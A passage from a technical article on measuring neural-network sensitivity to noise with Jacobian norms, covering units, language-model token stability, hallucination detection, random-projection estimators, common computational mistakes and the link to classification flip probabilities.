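People can easily mix rows by accident, because code usually computes the Jacobian at the normalised input while they tend to think of noise on the 0 to 1 scale. Combining 3.08 with 0.1 gives a mean squared output change that is 10.5 times too small.

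The scale may also differ between images. Novak and colleagues placed all their inputs on a sphere of radius √d, which amounts to giving each image a mean of zero and a variance of one. A norm in these units measures sensitivity to noise that scales with each image's contrast, but sensor noise doesn't shrink in a low-contrast image. A σ of 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale becomes 0.1 after normalising an image whose pixels have a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.033 for one with a standard deviation of 0.3. To study sensor noise, one should treat the normalisation as part of the network and differentiate with respect to the raw pixels.

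The problem is worse for tabular data, because each column can have its own unit. Suppose the first input of A is a length in metres. Switching to millimetres divides the first column of A by 1,000 and lowers the norm from 3 to 2.83, while switching to kilometres raises it to about 1,000. No unit is inherently correct, but reporting tr(JΣJᵀ) from the previous section avoids the problem. If the noise covariance Σ is expressed in the same units as the inputs, any change of units cancels.

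Image resolution also affects the norm. Suppose a network takes a finer image, averages each block of 2 × 2 pixels, and then does what it did before. The derivative for each fine pixel is a quarter of the old one, so the four pixels in a block together contribute 4 × 1/16 = 1/4 of the old squared norm, and the norm halves. This is right for independent noise on each fine pixel, because the average of four such errors has half the standard deviation of a single error. But a smudge that covers the whole block changes the output as much as before, even though the norm is lower.

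### A measure that does not depend on scale

Shu and Zhu (*Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, 2019) object to the Jacobian norm because it changes when the perturbed quantity is rescaled. They wanted to compare perturbations of an image with perturbations of the network's weights, or perturbations of the weights in two kinds of layer, and these have no obvious common unit. The objection matters less for input noise of a known level, because σ has the same units as the input, so rescaling the input changes σ and the norm by factors that cancel. It still applies when people compare norms without stating a noise level.

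Their alternative measures how fast a chosen quantity f changes relative to the change in the network's predictions. They usually take f to be the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The size of a change in the predictions comes from the Fisher information matrix,

G = Σ_k p_k (∇log p_k)(∇log p_k)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the classes. For a small input change v, the ratio of the two squared changes is (∇f·v)² / (vᵀGv), and the measure is the largest value of this ratio over all directions v that change the predictions. It equals ∇fᵀG†∇f, where G† is the pseudoinverse, which inverts G only along the directions in which G is not zero. Rescaling the input changes the top and bottom of the ratio by the same factor. Shu and Zhu prove that the measure is also unchanged by any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

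This invariance has a cost that is easy to see with two classes. The loss gradient is −(1 − p)g and G is p(1 − p)ggᵀ, so the measure is

(1 − p)² / (p(1 − p)) = (1 − p)/p.

The gradient g cancels out, and the result is the same with more classes provided the gradients of the logit differences are linearly independent. For a perturbation of the whole image, the measure therefore equals the odds against the correct label. A network with steep gradients gets the same value as one with gentle gradients if both are equally confident, so the measure is useless for predicting how far noise moves the output. It is more useful when the perturbation covers a few pixels. With ten classes, its value can then vary across the image, and Shu and Zhu used maps of it to choose which single pixel to attack.

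The table compares the measures for two classes when ‖g‖ = 1, with p again the probability of the correct class.

| Measure | p = 0.99 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the logit gap, ‖g‖ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability Jacobian, √2 · p(1 − p)‖g‖ | 0.014 | 0.354 | 0.014 |
| Loss gradient, (1 − p)‖g‖ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Shu and Zhu's measure, (1 − p)/p | 0.01 | 1 | 99 |

The measures in the last two rows require correctly labelled data, but they identify the confident mistake that the probability Jacobian misses.

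Shu and Zhu tested how well their measure finds outliers. They made 3,000 outliers by laying one MNIST digit over another, and compared their measure with what they call the Jacobian norm, which is the length of the loss gradient, not the matrix norm that Novak and colleagues used. The two methods had almost identical curves of true against false detections, but the new measure had clearly better precision, meaning that a larger share of the images it flagged were outliers. The experiment compares the two methods at finding bad training examples, and doesn't show which better predicts the effect of noise.

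### Training, test and unfamiliar inputs

The choice of inputs can reverse a comparison between two functions. Novak and colleagues give the example of x³ sin x, which looks far more complicated than the function x. Between −0.01 and 0.01, the slope of x³ sin x is at most 0.000004 in magnitude, while x has a slope of 1 everywhere. At x = 10, the slope of x³ sin x is about −1,000.

Averaging the Jacobian norm over the training inputs measures the network's sensitivity at the points it was trained to fit. This is the right average for checking whether a Jacobian penalty is working, because the penalty acts on those points. It is a poor guide to how the network will behave in use. A network that fits its training set almost perfectly tends to be very confident there, which makes the Jacobian norm of the probabilities small even where the logits change rapidly with the input.

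Shu and Zhu's figures for CIFAR10 suggest how large this difference in confidence can be. Their ResNet50 classified 99.8% of the training images and 88.7% of the test images correctly. The 90th percentile of their measure, computed here with the predicted label instead of the correct one, was 0.023 on training images and 0.343 on test images. If the formula (1 − p)/p applies, these values mean 98% and 74% confidence in the predicted label. For DenseNet121, another classifier, the measure rose from 0.0018 on training images to 0.097 on test images.

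Held-out test inputs are the natural choice for predicting how noise will affect a network in use, as long as it will receive the same kind of input. Percentiles are worth reporting beside the mean if the Jacobian norm varies widely between inputs. Shu and Zhu's measure did so on the ResNet50 test images, where its 99th percentile was about 39 times its 75th. Separate figures for correct and incorrect answers are also useful, since noise can't spoil an answer that is already wrong.

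Novak and colleagues found higher norms away from the training data than near it, so a low average on test images doesn't imply a low average on images from a new camera or a different hospital's scanner. The remedy is to measure the norm on images from the new setting, which don't need labels. Noisy copies of the test images are more useful than images of purely random pixels, which few networks will ever receive. The variance limits in the previous section also require these noisy copies.

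### Where to put the noise in a language model

A language model takes tokens as input, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens are discrete, so one can't add a small amount of noise to them. The model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and then computes further vectors, called hidden states, layer by layer. Researchers add the noise to these vectors because they are continuous.

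For the last hidden state h, the norm has a simple formula. The model multiplies h by an output matrix W, which has one row w_i for each token i in the vocabulary, to get the logits. Let o_i be the probability that softmax then gives to token i, and o the vector of these probabilities. The Jacobian of the probabilities with respect to h is (diag(o) − ooᵀ)W, and its row for token i is

o_i w_i − o_i Σ_k o_k w_k = o_i(w_i − μ), where μ = Σ_k o_k w_k.

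The vector μ is the average output row, weighted by probability. Adding up the squared lengths of the rows gives

‖J‖_F² = Σ_i o_i² ‖w_i − Σ_k o_k w_k‖².

One can calculate this from W and the probabilities alone, without differentiation. For two tokens it reduces to the square of √2 · o₁o₂‖w₁ − w₂‖, as in the two-class case.

The norm is small when one token has nearly all the probability, because w_i is then close to μ for that token and o_i is close to zero for the others. It is also small when the probability is spread over many tokens. If n tokens share the probability equally and their rows all lie at a distance r from μ, the norm is r/√n. The norm is large only when a few tokens share most of the probability.

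Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the formula in *Beyond Confidence* and use it to measure the stability of next-token predictions. Their score, the Token Constraint Bound, is 1/‖J‖_F, so a higher score means a lower norm. They tested it on the open model Llama-3.1-8B. On 309 varied prompts, the score had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of candidate tokens, 1/Σo_i², so the norm tended to be lower when probability was spread over more tokens. On 360 prompts chosen for confident predictions, that correlation was only 0.08. The score instead had a correlation of 0.62 with the gap between the top two logits, so the norm tended to be lower when the top token had a larger lead.

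The score doesn't measure how close the model is to choosing a different token. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny perturbation can change which one is chosen, yet the norm stays finite and the score stays well above zero. The numerator of 1 is also a large tolerance, because two probability vectors can never be more than √2 apart. Liu and colleagues treat the scores as relative values, but even relative comparisons are valid only within one model, because doubling W and halving h leaves every prediction unchanged but doubles the norm.

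A high score may also accompany a wrong answer. In one school maths problem, a worker earns $60 trimming 12 trees at $0.25 a branch, and the task is to find the number of branches trimmed per tree. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama answered correctly and the score was 8.2. When the prompt also included the irrelevant remark that the worker works seven days a week, Llama answered incorrectly and the score rose to 47. A third prompt kept the remark, left out the worked examples and included an instruction to use algebra. Llama's answer was wrong again, and the score was 49,450. Between the first and third prompts, the gap between the top two logits grew from 3.25 to 11.29, which multiplies the odds between those tokens by about 3,100. Much of the 6,000-fold fall in the norm is therefore due to the softmax effect described above.

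Liu and colleagues also chose prompts for a high score and then tested them with real changes of wording, including paraphrases, synonyms, reordered clauses and distracting sentences. Worst-case accuracy was 65% for these prompts, 40% for prompts chosen to make the target answer more probable, and 25% for the original prompts. This is the best evidence in the paper that the score relates to rewording. However, the search selected for accuracy as well as the score, so we can't tell how much the score contributed. Other figures, which the paper calls illustrative, link a higher score to lower accuracy. On multiple-choice exam questions, the original prompts averaged a score of 772 on a set with 90% accuracy and 1,983 on an ambiguous set with 40% accuracy.

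### Embedding noise and changes of wording

The formula for h leaves out every layer before the last, so it can't show how a change in the prompt affects h. Adding the noise to the input embeddings covers the whole network. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) does this to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. It focuses mainly on errors that a model repeats with confidence, because methods that look for uncertainty miss them.

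They take the model's own answer as the target, find the name or other key entity in it, and compute the gradient of the loss on that entity with respect to the weights of the last transformer block. They then add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the question and compute the gradient again. Their score is not a Jacobian norm but the length of the clean gradient times one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is high when the clean gradient is long and the noise changes its direction a lot.

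Liew and colleagues report results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would give 0.5. Across three models and four question sets, their method's AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.97 and was higher than that of all six rival methods in all 12 combinations. On Llama-3-8B with trivia questions, it was 0.81, against 0.72 for the best rival. In these tests, they used a measure of similar meaning to judge which answers were right. When they judged answers by shared words instead, the method came first in only six of the 12 combinations.

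A separate test used only questions that the model answered consistently five times in a row. The AUROC on these questions was between 0.70 and 0.78. It was 0.78 on reading-comprehension questions with Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.59 for semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning among several answers.

These results are weak evidence about sensitivity to small noise, because at the default setting of σ = 0.1 the noise was about 8 times as long as the embeddings in Llama-2-7B, 14 times in Llama-3-8B and 47 times in Mistral-7B. Liew and colleagues say that performance varies by less than 2% for σ between 0.001 and 1. That holds for trivia questions, but on reading comprehension their figures for Llama-2-7B range from 0.69 to 0.80. They interpret the method's tolerance of very large noise as a sign that hallucinations have a large-scale geometric signature. A simpler possible explanation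 is that noise this strong destroys the information in the question, and that much of the signal comes from the length of the clean gradient. Testing that length alone as a detector would help to decide between these explanations.

Embedding noise differs geometrically from any real change of wording. Gaussian noise moves every token a little in a random direction and almost never lands on another token's embedding. A paraphrase replaces some tokens completely, leaves others alone, and often changes the length of the text. Replacing a token is also a large step. If two embeddings have equal norm and are at right angles, the distance between them is about 1.4 times that norm. Even if the linear approximation held for such a step, the relevant covariance would be that of real substitutions, which need not be isotropic.

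Liew and colleagues compared their noise with changes to the text, but only as ways of detecting hallucinations. Noise gave a higher AUROC than paraphrasing in five of six cases, for example 0.81 against 0.76 on Llama-3-8B with trivia questions. Adding an irrelevant sentence about coffee also gave 0.81. Two methods can detect hallucinations equally well while changing the output in different ways, so these results don't show that noise resembles changes to the text. The six figures for the prompt "Please answer this:" also need checking, because they are identical to those for embedding noise.

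In *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a simplified attention model to derive how much the input embedding can change with the output guaranteed to stay within a set tolerance. This limit shrinks as the norms of the embeddings and hidden states grow. Their experiments use real prompts instead of noise. They gave models many versions of a prompt for each question and measured how much the answers varied, with 0 meaning no variation. On competition mathematics, the variation was 0.475 for Llama2-7b and 0.097 for Qwen3-8b.

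That design measures sensitivity to wording directly, and anyone concerned with rewording should do the same. The embedding Jacobian could still serve as a first screen that takes little compute. One could test this by computing the norm for a set of prompts, rewording each prompt several ways, and checking whether answers change more for the prompts with larger norms.

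## Computing the norm

There are three ways to get the Jacobian norm at a chosen input. Computing every row or column of the Jacobian gives the exact norm but is slow when the network has many inputs and many outputs. Multiplying the Jacobian by a few random vectors gives an estimate from as little as one backward pass. Adding noise to the input and measuring how far the output moves requires no derivatives, so it works on a network that one can only query.

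### Exact computation

The usual exact method computes the Jacobian one row at a time, using one backward pass per output. It squares each row's entries, adds them to a running total and discards the row. For a network with C outputs, the total after C backward passes is ‖J‖_F². All the passes share one forward pass, and only one row of the Jacobian has to be in memory at a time. For a batch, the method sums output i over the batch before differentiating. One backward pass then gives row i for every input, as long as no input affects another's output.

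Forward mode computes the columns of the Jacobian instead of its rows. According to *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* (2026), each Jacobian-vector product takes about as much computation as one forward evaluation and doesn't require storing activations for a backward pass. Forward mode is the better choice when the network has fewer inputs than outputs, such as one that turns 20 sensor readings into an embedding of 512 numbers.

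Calculating the norm exactly takes little compute for a digit classifier. With ten logits, the 10,000 MNIST test images require 100,000 row gradients, or 1,000 backward passes in batches of 100. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images and 1,000 classes, so the exact calculation requires 50 million row gradients, 1,000 times as many gradients as a single random projection per image requires.

Exact Jacobians can also be computed for parts of a language model. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports them from the middle block to the last block for four models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on 96 prompts. The Jacobian for a whole sequence is much larger. If 1,000 tokens each have a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the Jacobian between two layers has about 17 trillion entries. *Chaos in reason* (2026) avoids computing such a large matrix by treating one sub-block at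 a time. However, the norms of the sub-blocks can't be combined into the norm of the whole network, which also depends on whether each block stretches the directions that the previous block stretched.

### Random projection

A random vector v with C uncorrelated entries, each with mean zero and variance 1, satisfies E[vvᵀ] = I. One backward pass gives vᵀJ, whose squared length estimates ‖J‖_F². Repeating this with new vectors and averaging the squared lengths improves the estimate.

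The estimate is unbiased because

‖vᵀJ‖² = vᵀJJᵀv = tr(JJᵀvvᵀ),

and only v is random. Replacing vvᵀ with its average, I, leaves tr(JJᵀ), which is ‖J‖_F². A random vector with d entries works equally well on the other side, since E‖Jv‖² = tr(JᵀJ) is the same number. This is the derivation of the noise formula again, with v in place of the noise. Numerical analysts call it the Hutchinson or Girard–Hutchinson estimator.

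Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, prove both versions and use vᵀJ in practice. The backward pass for vᵀJ can reuse the forward pass from training, whereas the standard PyTorch function for Jv runs the network again. The advantage of Jv is that v is in the same space as the noise. If v has covariance Σ instead of I, the average of ‖Jv‖² is tr(JΣJᵀ), the quantity for noise that is correlated or has unequal variances. Walker and colleagues also remove v's component along the input x, which gives the squared norm over all directions perpendicular to x.

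### The algorithm of Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida

Hoffman and colleagues use random vectors of length 1. For a batch of inputs, their algorithm runs as follows.

1. Set a running total to zero.
2. For each input, draw C numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide them by the length of the vector they form. The result, v̂, points in a random direction.
3. Multiply each logit by the matching entry of v̂ and add up the products over the whole batch, which gives a single number.
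4. Differentiate that number with respect to the inputs. Each input affects only its own logits, so its part of the gradient is its own v̂ᵀJ.
5. Add up the squared lengths of these gradients, multiply by C, divide by the number of inputs and by the number of projections, and add the result to the total.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each further projection.

In training, one more step differentiates the total with respect to the weights.

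Step 5 includes the factor C because v̂ has unit length. As with the fixed-length noise earlier, E[v̂v̂ᵀ] = I/C, so ‖v̂ᵀJ‖² averages ‖J‖_F²/C. Hoffman and colleagues include the factor in their pseudocode and in the formula for the expectation, but omit it from their next formula, for the average over a finite sample. Using that formula with ten classes gives a squared norm ten times too small. In training, the error only weakens the penalty by a constant factor, so it may go unnoticed for a long time.

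### How noisy the estimates are

For a Gaussian vector v, the variance of ‖vᵀJ‖² is

2·tr((JJᵀ)²),

which is twice the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. To see why, choose axes along the singular directions of J. The estimate is then a sum of terms s²g², where s is a singular value and g is a standard normal variable, and g² has variance 2. J and Jᵀ have the same non-zero singular values, so Jv has the same variance as vᵀJ.

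Dividing the variance by the fourth power of the norm gives the relative variance, which is at most 2 divided by the stable rank. An estimate from one vector is therefore poor when most of the sensitivity lies along one direction, and much better when it is spread across many directions.

A unit vector gives a smaller variance,

[2C·tr((JJᵀ)²) − 2‖J‖_F⁴] / (C + 2).

A Gaussian vector's length and direction are independent, so the Gaussian estimate equals the unit-vector estimate times an independent factor, ‖v‖²/C. This factor has mean 1 and mean square (C + 2)/C. Removing its effect from the Gaussian case gives the formula above.

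The Jacobian of the two-unit ReLU network from earlier is J = [[3, 0], [4, 0]], with ‖J‖_F² = 25. Its only non-zero singular value is 5, so tr((JJᵀ)²) = 625. The estimate of ‖J‖_F² therefore has a variance of 1,250 with a Gaussian vector and 312.5 with a unit vector. The standard deviations are 35.4 and 17.7, compared with a true value of 25.

Two other kinds of vector are common. One has entries of +1 or −1 with equal probability. For these random signs, Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, give a variance that, apart from their normalisation, is

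2 Σ_{i≠j} (g_i·g_j)²,

where g_i is row i of J. It is zero when the rows are at right angles to each other. The other option is to pick one row at random, which amounts to a vector with a single non-zero entry. *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2024) reports that sampling outputs in this way gave stable values over 20 trials on a trained ResNet-18. Sampling individual entries worked too, but it saves little time, since a backward pass for one entry produces the whole row.

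The standard deviations for the example are as follows.

| Random vector | Using vᵀJ | Using Jv |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| Random signs | 24 | 0 |
| Unit length, result times 2 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| One row or column at random, result times 2 | 7 | 25 |

*Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) describes random signs as the choice with minimal variance, which is true among vectors with independent entries. The entries of a random unit vector aren't independent, and here unit vectors give lower variance than random signs for vᵀJ. No choice has the lowest variance for every matrix, but unit vectors never have higher variance than Gaussian ones.

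Hoffman and colleagues also derive a limit on the unit vector's relative variance that holds for any network:

2(C − 1)/(C + 2).

An estimate of the squared Frobenius norm from a single random projection has the largest relative variance when the Jacobian has only one non-zero singular value. The variance divided by the square of the true value is then 1.5 for C = 10 outputs and 1.99 for C = 1,000, so the standard deviation is 122% or 141% of the true value.

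Averaging over inputs makes such noisy estimates usable. If 100 inputs have equal squared norms and each gets its own random vector, the errors shrink tenfold, to at most 12% and 14% of the mean. They shrink less if a few inputs dominate the average. With the earlier norms of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16, averaging over the five inputs barely reduces the relative error, because almost all of it comes from the last input.

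For a single input to a ten-class network, computing all ten rows of the Jacobian exactly makes more sense than random projection. Both take ten backward passes, but the exact rows have no error, while ten independent projections can still be off by 39%. A compromise is to make the random unit vectors orthogonal to each other. Compared with k independent vectors, this multiplies the variance by (C − k)/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes, so the variance is zero when k = C.

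### What newer estimators add

With independent projections, the error falls as 1/√k for k products, so halving it takes four times as many products. The error of Hutch++, a method from 2021, falls faster, as 1/k. As *Make the most of what you have* (2025) explains, Hutch++ uses some of the products to find a low-rank approximation that captures the largest part of the matrix. It computes that part exactly and uses random vectors only for the remainder.

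Hutch++ has to wait for its early products before it can choose the later ones. Chen, Halikias and colleagues (2026), in *Hutch#*, get the same rate with vectors chosen in advance. Draw r Gaussian vectors ω for the input side and r Gaussian vectors ψ for the output side. The estimate is

(1/r) Σ‖Jω‖² + (1/r) Σ‖ψᵀJ‖² − (1/r²) ΣΣ(ψᵀJω)².

The expected value of each of the three terms has magnitude ‖J‖_F², so the total's does too. The variance is (2/r²)(tr((JJᵀ)²) + ‖J‖_F⁴), and the calculation requires 2r products. If J has one non-zero singular value, 100 products give a relative error of 4%, compared with 14% for ordinary projections.

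Hutch#'s advantage depends on the singular values. By these formulas, it overtakes ordinary Gaussian projection after 8 products when there is one non-zero singular value, but only after 44 when there are ten equal ones. An exact answer for ten logits takes ten products, so the method has almost no benefit there. It could help with a thousand classes or a large embedding when one needs an accurate norm at a single input. Chen and colleagues also give a weighted mixture of the two estimators, which had the lowest error of the three in every test, though Hutch++ usually did better still. They tested all these methods on synthetic 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, not on networks.

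The same kind of product can be used to estimate more than the norm. In *RB-LDC*, Jeong, Jeon and Kim (2026) study decoders that turn a compressed image code back into a picture. They average the outer product of Jᵀu with itself over random vectors u and over inputs, which gives an unbiased estimate of the matrix E[JᵀJ]. The trace of this matrix is the mean squared norm, and the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which noise changes the output most. For one decoder, the largest eigenvalue for a block of the code was 408 times the smallest.

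Statistics computed from a matrix averaged over examples may need more inputs than the expected Jacobian norm does. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) shows that averaging over M examples overestimates the matrix's squared Frobenius norm by an amount proportional to 1/M but does not bias its trace.

In *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025) estimate the Jacobian's largest row norm, which belongs to the output most sensitive to noise. They multiply a vector of random signs X by JJᵀ, then multiply the result by X entry by entry. The average over draws of X estimates the squared length of every row. They then compute exactly the row with the highest estimate, which removes much of the estimation error from the final figure.

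### Measuring without derivatives

If only the network's outputs are available, draw a standard Gaussian vector z and compute

‖f(x + σz) − f(x)‖² / σ².

Averaged over many z, this approaches ‖J‖_F² as σ shrinks. It costs one forward pass for the clean input and one for each z.

When σ is too large, the result includes the curvature terms and border crossings described earlier. For the two-unit network at σ = 1, it averages 65.9 instead of 25. The difference is a bias if the goal is to estimate the Jacobian norm, but 65.9 is the right figure for the network's response to noise at σ = 1.

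A symmetric difference removes much of this bias for a smooth function:

‖f(x + σz) − f(x − σz)‖² / (4σ²).

The squared terms in the expansion of f are the same on both sides of x, so they cancel in the symmetric difference. For f(x) = x², the symmetric version averages exactly 4x² at any σ, while the one-sided version averages 4x² + 3σ². The symmetric version needs two forward passes for each z. *JaRS* (2026) uses symmetric differences to find which parts of an image a diffusion model has memorised, and runs all the forward passes in one batch. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses them along random unit directions for a related measure of robustness.

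Random directions are useful here because computing a full Jacobian by finite differences takes at least one forward pass per input coordinate, as *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026) points out. The newer estimators don't help with a black box, because they need products with both J and its transpose, and a black box gives only approximations to Jz. Chen and colleagues note that with products from only one side, no method improves on the 1/√k rate in the worst case.

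Making σ tiny causes a different problem, because rounding errors can then distort the estimate. Suppose each of ten logits has an independent rounding error of about 10⁻⁶, which is plausible for 32-bit arithmetic. The errors in the two forward passes add about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to the squared difference. After dividing by σ², the estimate is too high by 0.2 at σ = 10⁻⁵ and by 20 at σ = 10⁻⁶. At still lower σ, the noise may be too small to change the stored pixel values, and the estimate can drop to zero.

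For some networks this leaves a narrow range of usable noise levels. The linear approximation for the CLIP encoder was already wrong by 10% at a noise level of 0.05 grey levels, or σ = 0.0002 on the 0 to 1 scale. With rounding errors like those above, σ would have to lie between roughly 0.00001 and 0.0002. In the 16-bit format bfloat16 there may be no usable range, since neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are one grey level apart.

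### Errors and how they show

Many mistakes change the result by a constant factor and cause no other visible error. The examples below show how some of them affect the squared norm of J = [[3, 0], [4, 0]], which should be 25.

| Mistake | Average result |
|---|---|
| Using unit vectors without the factor C | 12.5 |
| Averaging ten gradients vᵀJ before squaring | 2.5 |
| Differentiating the plain sum of the logits | 49 |

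Li and colleagues warn against averaging before squaring, which makes the result too small by a factor equal to the number of projections. They also analyse averaging all the outputs before differentiating. This keeps only the gradient that the outputs share, so the result can be zero even when each output is very sensitive. For example, a Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (−3, 0) has a squared norm of 18, but its rows sum to zero.

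Another constant factor comes from the definition of σ. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines σ² as the mean squared length of the whole perturbation, so its formula for the output change is σ²‖J‖_F²/d. Using a per-coordinate σ in this formula makes the prediction too small by a factor of d, which is 784 for an MNIST image.

Taking the square root of a noisy estimate of the squared norm gives a norm that is too low on average. In the example, one Gaussian projection has a length of 5|g|, which averages 3.99 instead of 5. Averaging ten squared lengths before taking the root gives 4.88. Adding more inputs doesn't remove the bias if the code takes a root for each input. When this bias is present, the average norm rises with the number of projections per input. To compute a root mean square, the code can average the squares over all the inputs and take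 one root at the end. The mean of the unsquared norm requires exact rows or many projections per input.

In training mode, batch normalisation rescales each unit's values using the mean and variance of the current batch. Each input therefore affects the outputs for the others, and the gradient for one image includes its effects on those outputs. This shows up as a norm that changes when the same image appears in a different batch. Evaluation mode uses stored averages instead, which keeps the inputs separate.

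Dropout, which switches off random units during training, distorts finite-difference estimates more than gradient-based ones. Gradients still give the norm of a randomly thinned network, but finite differences compare clean and noisy passes that use different units, so the outputs differ even without input noise. If that difference has a mean square of 1, dividing by σ² adds 10,000 to the estimate at σ = 0.01. If the estimate grows a hundredfold whenever σ falls tenfold, dropout or rounding is the likely cause.

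Low precision can also affect the backward pass. A gradient of length 0.05 with equal entries over 150,528 pixels has entries of about 0.00013. In float16, the square of each entry rounds to zero, so the estimated norm is zero too. Converting the gradient to 32 bits before squaring prevents this. Some graphics processors also round the numbers in matrix products to about three digits, even when they are stored in 32 bits. This rounding affects finite differences most.

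### A checking routine

The first step is to switch the network to evaluation mode and run the same input twice. The outputs should agree to within rounding error. If they don't, dropout or some other source of randomness is still active.

The next test is to run the code on a linear network with a known matrix. For [[3, 0], [4, 0]], the exact method must return 25. The average of 10,000 Gaussian projections has a standard error of 0.35, so it should fall between about 24 and 26. This test catches every mistake in the table above. After that, one can compare the exact squared norm with the average of many projections on a few real inputs, once in 32-bit and once in 64-bit arithmetic. If the network has too many outputs for the exact method, a smaller copy with ten outputs can take its place. On the full network, two separate sets of projections for the same inputs should agree to within their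 standard errors.

The final step is to compare the norm with the effect of real noise, using a fixed set of Gaussian vectors z and values of σ from about 10⁻⁶ to the noise level of interest. For each σ, a plot with logarithmic axes shows ‖f(x + σz) − f(x)‖², averaged over the vectors and inputs, against σ². The same plot shows the prediction σ²‖J‖_F², averaged over the same inputs. Using the same vectors at every σ keeps sampling error from making the curve jagged.

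Over some middle range of noise levels, the measured points should lie on the predicted line. If they run parallel to it but above or below, the calculation is probably missing a factor or mixing units, such as a norm for normalised pixels with a σ for raw ones. If they level off at the left, where the noise is weakest, rounding error or dropout is keeping the measured change from shrinking further. If they leave the line at the right, the code may still be correct, because the noise has become too strong for the linear approximation. From there on, the measured points describe the network's behaviour better than the line does.

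## What the norm says about random noise and about worst-case inputs

The Jacobian norm gives the typical size of the change that random noise causes in the logits, but users of a classifier usually want to know how often noise changes the predicted class. That also depends on the margin and on how the perturbation arises. A perturbation of fixed length can move the output dozens of times further if an adversary picks its direction than if the direction is random.

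### From the norm to the chance of an error

Take two classes, and assume that the network is linear over the range of the noise. Let m be the margin of a correct answer and g the gradient of the gap between the two logits. Noise δ changes the gap from m to m + g·δ. If the noise is Gaussian, g·δ has mean zero and standard deviation σ‖g‖, and the answer flips when g·δ falls below −m. The chance of a flip is therefore

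Φ(−m / (σ‖g‖)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t. With m = 2, ‖g‖ = 4 and σ = 0.25, the gap has a standard deviation of 1. The margin is two standard deviations, so noise flips the answer 2.3% of the time.

The mean squared output change alone gives a much weaker result. Since a gap changes by at most √2 times the distance the logits move, a flip requires a movement of at least m/√2. The squared movement averages σ²‖J‖_F², and a non-negative quantity with mean a can reach b at most a fraction a/b of the time (Markov's inequality). Hence, to first order,

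chance of a flip ≤ 2σ²‖J‖_F² / m².

This bound holds for any number of classes and any isotropic noise. Suppose the two logits in the example move by equal and opposite amounts. The rows of J are then g/2 and −g/2, so ‖J‖_F² = 4 + 4 = 8 and the bound is 25%, eleven times the true chance.

Gaussian noise allows a tighter bound, because no gap has a standard deviation above √2 · σ‖J‖_F. With C classes, the chance of a flip is at most (C − 1) · Φ(−m / (√2 · σ‖J‖_F)). In the two-class example, this bound equals the true chance of 2.3%, because the logits move oppositely, which makes ‖g‖ as large as the norm allows. With ten classes and the same norm, margin and noise, the bound is 20%. The ratio between the two bounds grows as the noise gets weaker. At σ = 0.125, the true chance in the two-class example is 0.003%, but the bound that ignores the shape of the noise is still 6.3%.

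All these formulas contain the margin. With the slope and noise of the example, a margin of 0.5 gives a 31% chance of a flip and a margin of 4 gives 0.003%, though the Jacobian norm is the same in both cases. We therefore can't use the norm to predict how many answers noise will change unless we also know the margins.

### Several classes at once

With more than two classes, noise can push any of several rivals above the leading class. Adding up their separate chances double-counts noise vectors that lift two rivals above it. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, avoid this by treating all the rivals together. They divide the leading class's lead over each rival by σ times the length of that lead's gradient. The prediction stays the same if a set of correlated normal variables, one per rival, all stay below these values.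 The correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between the corresponding gradients. If two rivals are each two standard deviations behind, the chance of a flip is 2.3% when the gradients coincide and 4.5% when they are at right angles.

Han and colleagues point out that g·δ adds up small contributions from many pixels, so by the central limit theorem it is close to normal for most kinds of independent pixel noise, even if the noise isn't Gaussian. This approximation fails if a few pixels dominate the gradient.

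The calculation is much faster than counting flips. For 50 images and a ResNet18 classifier, Han and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a graphics processor to classify 10,000 noisy copies of each image, and two seconds for the formula. (Their text gives the speed-up as 35-fold, which doesn't match these times.)

However, the formula is a linear approximation, so it can be inaccurate at larger noise levels. The two-unit ReLU network from earlier has logits of 6 and 8 at x = (2, −0.5), so the second class leads by 2. At σ = 0.5, the formula gives a 0.003% chance of a flip. The true chance is 11.5%, because noise can switch on the second unit, which shifts the logits strongly towards the first class.

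Han and colleagues' other estimator reduces this problem. It averages the network's outputs over noisy copies of the input, then uses the gaps and gradients of that average. In the two-unit network, it gives 24% with many copies, which is too high but at least shows that there is a danger. On the ResNet18, it was more accurate than the plain formula, and five noisy copies per image were enough.

### Random and worst-case changes of equal length

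A random step of length r changes the output by a root-mean-square distance of r‖J‖_F/√d, while the worst step of the same length changes it by r‖J‖₂. The ratio is

√d · ‖J‖₂ / ‖J‖_F = √(d / stable rank).

A CIFAR10 image has d = 3,072 numbers. If the Jacobian has rank one, the worst direction moves the output 55 times as far as a typical random direction. With ten logits, the stable rank can be as high as 10, which lowers the ratio to 17.5. One can find the ratio at a particular input by computing the ten rows of J and taking the eigenvalues of the 10 × 10 matrix JJᵀ, which are the squared singular values of J.

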